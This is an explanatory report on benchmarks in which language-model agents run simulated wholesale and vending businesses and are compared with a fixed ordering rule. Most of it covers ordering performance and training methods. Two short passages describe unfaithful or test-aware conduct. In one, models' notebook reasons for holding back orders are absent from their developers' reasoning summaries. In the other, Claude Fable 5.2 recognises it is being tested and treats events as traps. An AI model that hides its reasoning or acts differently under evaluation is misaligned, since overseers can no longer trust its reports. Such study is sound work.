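The fixed rule orders 30 kg from the cheapest supplier when booked orders total 10 kg, walk-in demand is 18 kg a day, delivery takes one day and 25 kg is in stock or on its way. The sum is 10 + 45 − 25, where 45 kg is 2.5 days of walk-in demand. The rule makes an emergency purchase only if the price is within 5 per cent of what the customer pays. It keeps no notes and uses the same formula whatever happens to customers or suppliers.

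The rule is a fixed policy that uses the same formula each time to calculate orders from sales and stock. It never estimates later rewards. Its extra day and a half of stock prevents many empty shelves and short deliveries, which avoids much of the delayed harm without the rule having to detect it. The researchers who wrote the formula knew that empty shelves hide demand and built in a correction, whereas the models had to produce one themselves.

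### Three models ahead of the rule

Sixteen models each attempted the 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 valid runs. The table gives average profit per quarter for the rule and seven of the models. "Changed" quarters are those with customer loss or a supplier shock.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
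| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only the top three models beat the rule's average, and none beat it in every run. A scripted expert, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and protects every customer from the first day, earned $10,795. A program that knew the future earned $16,923.

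The models were weakest in the changed quarters. Fifteen of the 16 made a profit on average in normal quarters, but only five did in changed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the rule when customers did not react to short deliveries, but about $7,900 less when conditions changed. Most of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the rule came from normal quarters.

The researchers selected tasks in which delayed effects matter. They started with 42 candidates and kept a type of change only if ignoring it would cost a buyer at least 0.25 per cent of normal revenue in at least four of the six businesses. They excluded a fall in outside demand, for example, because ignoring it cost too little. The results therefore do not show how often delayed effects matter in real trade. All six simulated businesses are also in the same trade. The researchers based demand and prices on public data, but chose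 for themselves how strongly customers would react.

### Diagnoses without action

Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models in more detail across 485 runs. All nine bought 5 to 42 per cent less produce than the rule, and runs with smaller purchases had lower earnings.

The models often bought less than they forecast they would need. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a numerical forecast of demand for an item, it stocked less than 60 per cent of that amount. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a "modest increase", but broccoli ran out again on nine of the next ten days.

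Stocking less than the forecast can be sensible, because unsold produce loses value. The researchers therefore looked at 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had often run out of an item during a week and had written in its notes that it should stock more. The models raised their orders in only eight of these cases. When the researchers replayed the episodes with orders that followed the notes, the value of the business rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

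The models were also slow to protect customers. In 69 of the 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries, a model wrote that falling orders were connected to its own shortfalls. In only 12 of those did it also extend protection to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. On Day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, and it did not switch on protection until Day 71.

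These counts somewhat understate the models' performance, because a model that protects its customers from the start has few shortfalls to connect with anything. Gemini 4 Argon had full protection in place by Day 14 in every customer-loss quarter. In one run it protected two customers on Day 2 and left four exposed. On Day 10 it detected that only the four exposed customers' orders had fallen, by about half, and it protected them the same morning.

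Such responses were too rare for any model to show a clear overall tendency to adapt. Claude Fable 5.1 extended protection by 13 percentage points between Day 14 and Day 88 of customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in normal quarters, where customers did not react, so the 13-point increase does not show that it was learning. None of the 15 models compared in this way increased protection significantly more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones.

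### Why this is not daily reward maximisation

A buyer who cared only about today's profit would order no wholesale stock, because it arrives a day or more later. The models ordered some, but too little. Planning only a few days ahead would not explain the shortage either, since the broccoli they didn't order would have sold within days.

An agent that undervalued the future would leave customers unprotected, but some models erred in the opposite direction. Gemini 4 Carbon protected every customer even all through normal quarters, when protection often loses money immediately and does nothing for later orders.

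The wholesale buyers often worked out a later consequence in their notes and then placed an order that did not reflect it, which suggests poor follow-through. Schmied and colleagues similarly found that a model correctly identified the button a rule recommended and then pressed another. The agents that searched knowledge graphs, by contrast, fell into traps because their scores left out where the links led.

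The reason the models failed to follow through is less clear. They may have given too much weight to avoiding waste, or failed to retain a conclusion over dozens of tool calls. Some lost their notes. The notebook rejected any entry that was too long, and Gemini 4 Argon often failed to save a shorter version. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything.

The models' published reasoning does not settle the question. Bansal and colleagues found 91 decisions for which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in its notebook a reason for holding back an order. For each of these decisions, that reason was missing from the reasoning summaries supplied by the model's developer.

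### Training on daily scores

The researchers' first attempt to train a buyer came closest to testing step-by-step optimisation. They trained one skill, reordering onions while allowing for hidden demand, and scored each morning's order separately against the fixed rule's order. The daily scores rose with training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement did not carry over to other businesses.

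The score did not account for several ways one order affects the rest of the business. Products from the same supplier share a truck, and the supplier charges a fee if the whole load is too light. Today's onions are still ageing in storage when tomorrow's arrive. Money spent on onions is not available for anything else. Training on the daily score encouraged large orders of a single item, some of which did not fit in storage. In early versions, the business turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter.

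The daily score was too narrow because it left out other products and later days. A farsighted agent that considered only onions could have made some of the same mistakes. The experiment therefore combines a short horizon with a misspecified reward and cannot show how much harm each did.

Imitating good buyers one action at a time also failed. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable runs, which cut its error in predicting the next piece of text by almost half. But when it took over earlier runs from 24 positions saved at Day 60, it broke down 17 times, usually by writing a tool call in the wrong format, and it never earned more than the model it replaced. The transcripts contained the successful buyers' actions but not their private reasoning, which may be why copying them worked so badly.

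### Training on the rest of the quarter

Rewarding only the final result avoids a misleading daily score but makes it harder to tell which actions helped. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, explain that common training methods give every action in a run the same credit, so a useless step in a successful run gets as much credit as a useful one. The problem is worse in longer tasks because each later action adds more random variation to the result.

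Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by starting late in the quarter. They replayed an earlier run by a leading model up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, then continued from there four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. All four started from the same position and faced the same chance events, so differences in profit came from at most 30 mornings of decisions.

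The training method then compared each reward with the average of the four:

(reward − average) / average

If one of the four continuations succeeds, the average is 1/4, so the success scores +3 and each failure scores −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning.

The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward, with a score of −$65,000 for a run that broke down. Suppose one of four runs breaks down and the other three each lose $20,000. Training compares each surviving run with the average of the other three, which is −$35,000, so a loss of $20,000 counts as $15,000 better than expected and is encouraged. From the same starting positions, the share of runs that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent with dollar rewards, compared with 94 per cent with rewards of 0 or 1. The two methods also differed in other details.

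The final test used a business that did not appear in training. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8 each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions, which included protecting every customer, starting on the first day.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Protected every customer from the first day | 10 of 12 quarters | 12 of 12 quarters |
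| Withdrew protection, times per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 quarters | 1 of 12 quarters |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but not noticeably better at recognising hidden demand. Profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could easily be due to chance. In the business used to develop the instructions, the trained version earned $859 less than the untrained one, counting only completed quarters, with a standard error of $1,756.

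### What steady protection cost

Keeping to a policy can help an agent that tends to misread new evidence. In its worst quarter, the untrained model saw a customer place a normal onion order after a short delivery and concluded that shortfalls did no harm. It withdrew protection 31 times over two days. The business then delivered 441 kg less than its customers had ordered and ended the quarter with a loss of $13,913.

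The wording of the instructions had a similar effect. When the instructions allowed the model to drop protection that was clearly uneconomic, it went back to deciding item by item and lost an average of $4,473 per quarter on the development business. Without this exception, it made a small profit.

Firm protection did not make the test business profitable, though. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases and GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190, although both obtained almost the same total supply relative to demand. The trained model bought locally on 72 of the 90 days. About 90 per cent of its emergency spending went on goods it could have ordered earlier from a wholesaler on credit.

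Bansal and colleagues suspect another of their instructions, which told the model to hold no more of an item than it could sell before the shop marked down the price. The shop marked down 12 of the 20 items after two days, although the produce stayed good for at least a week. The model held less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took 1.3 days. The fixed rule aims for enough stock to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half.

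The low stock also made the model depend on an unreliable supplier. After the supplier shock, the model noted that this supplier was cancelling 15 to 20 per cent of cases, yet it increased the supplier's share of its orders from 67 to 75 per cent. The reliable alternatives took two days to deliver, which was too long for a business with so little stock. Emergency purchases used up cash, and in five of the 12 quarters some of them failed because the business didn't have enough money. The model followed its commitment to customers more faithfully, but holding so little stock made this expensive.

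### Other simulated businesses

A fixed rule also beats the models in a much longer simulation. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.63 million, and only three of 16 models ever finished with more than they started with. A rule with fixed prices and a small set of target customers reached $15.76 million. The comparison favours the rule because the researchers reported the best of many versions they tried in the simulator, whereas each model had only three attempts.

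When the simulation was shortened to 50 days, none of the models tested finished with more than its starting cash, so planning over 500 days was not the only difficulty. But a shorter period also leaves less time to recover what the company spends at the start.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates diagnosis from action more cleanly. Language models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port, come and go regardless of what the models do. Four models identified 84 to 88 per cent of the problems, usually within a week. Yet two of them had higher costs than a rule that ignored all warning signs and topped up stock to the same level every week. That level was about 93 units, enough for four weeks of average demand (20 units a week) plus a safety margin of 13.

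In *STOCKTAKE*, models could recognise a disruption and still respond too little or too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port, then stopped ordering by sea because it counted goods stuck behind the blockage as usable stock. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, a four-week price guarantee and far more stock than it needed.

Scores on *Vending-Bench*, the best-known of these tests, are improving quickly, but they depend on more than foresight. In the original version, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or got stuck in unproductive loops, and these failures were not clearly linked to a full memory. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon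 Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the three models that beat the rule in SMB Bench, came twelfth in a different test, which involved running a vending machine for a year, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Much like the cautious produce buyers, it placed small orders and so missed wholesale discounts. But it also recognised that it was being tested and suspected that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints were traps, which may have affected how it traded.

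A trial with real money has so far been too short to reveal many delayed effects. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money. The trial lasted 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Spending little helps limit losses over three days, even if advertising would have paid off later.
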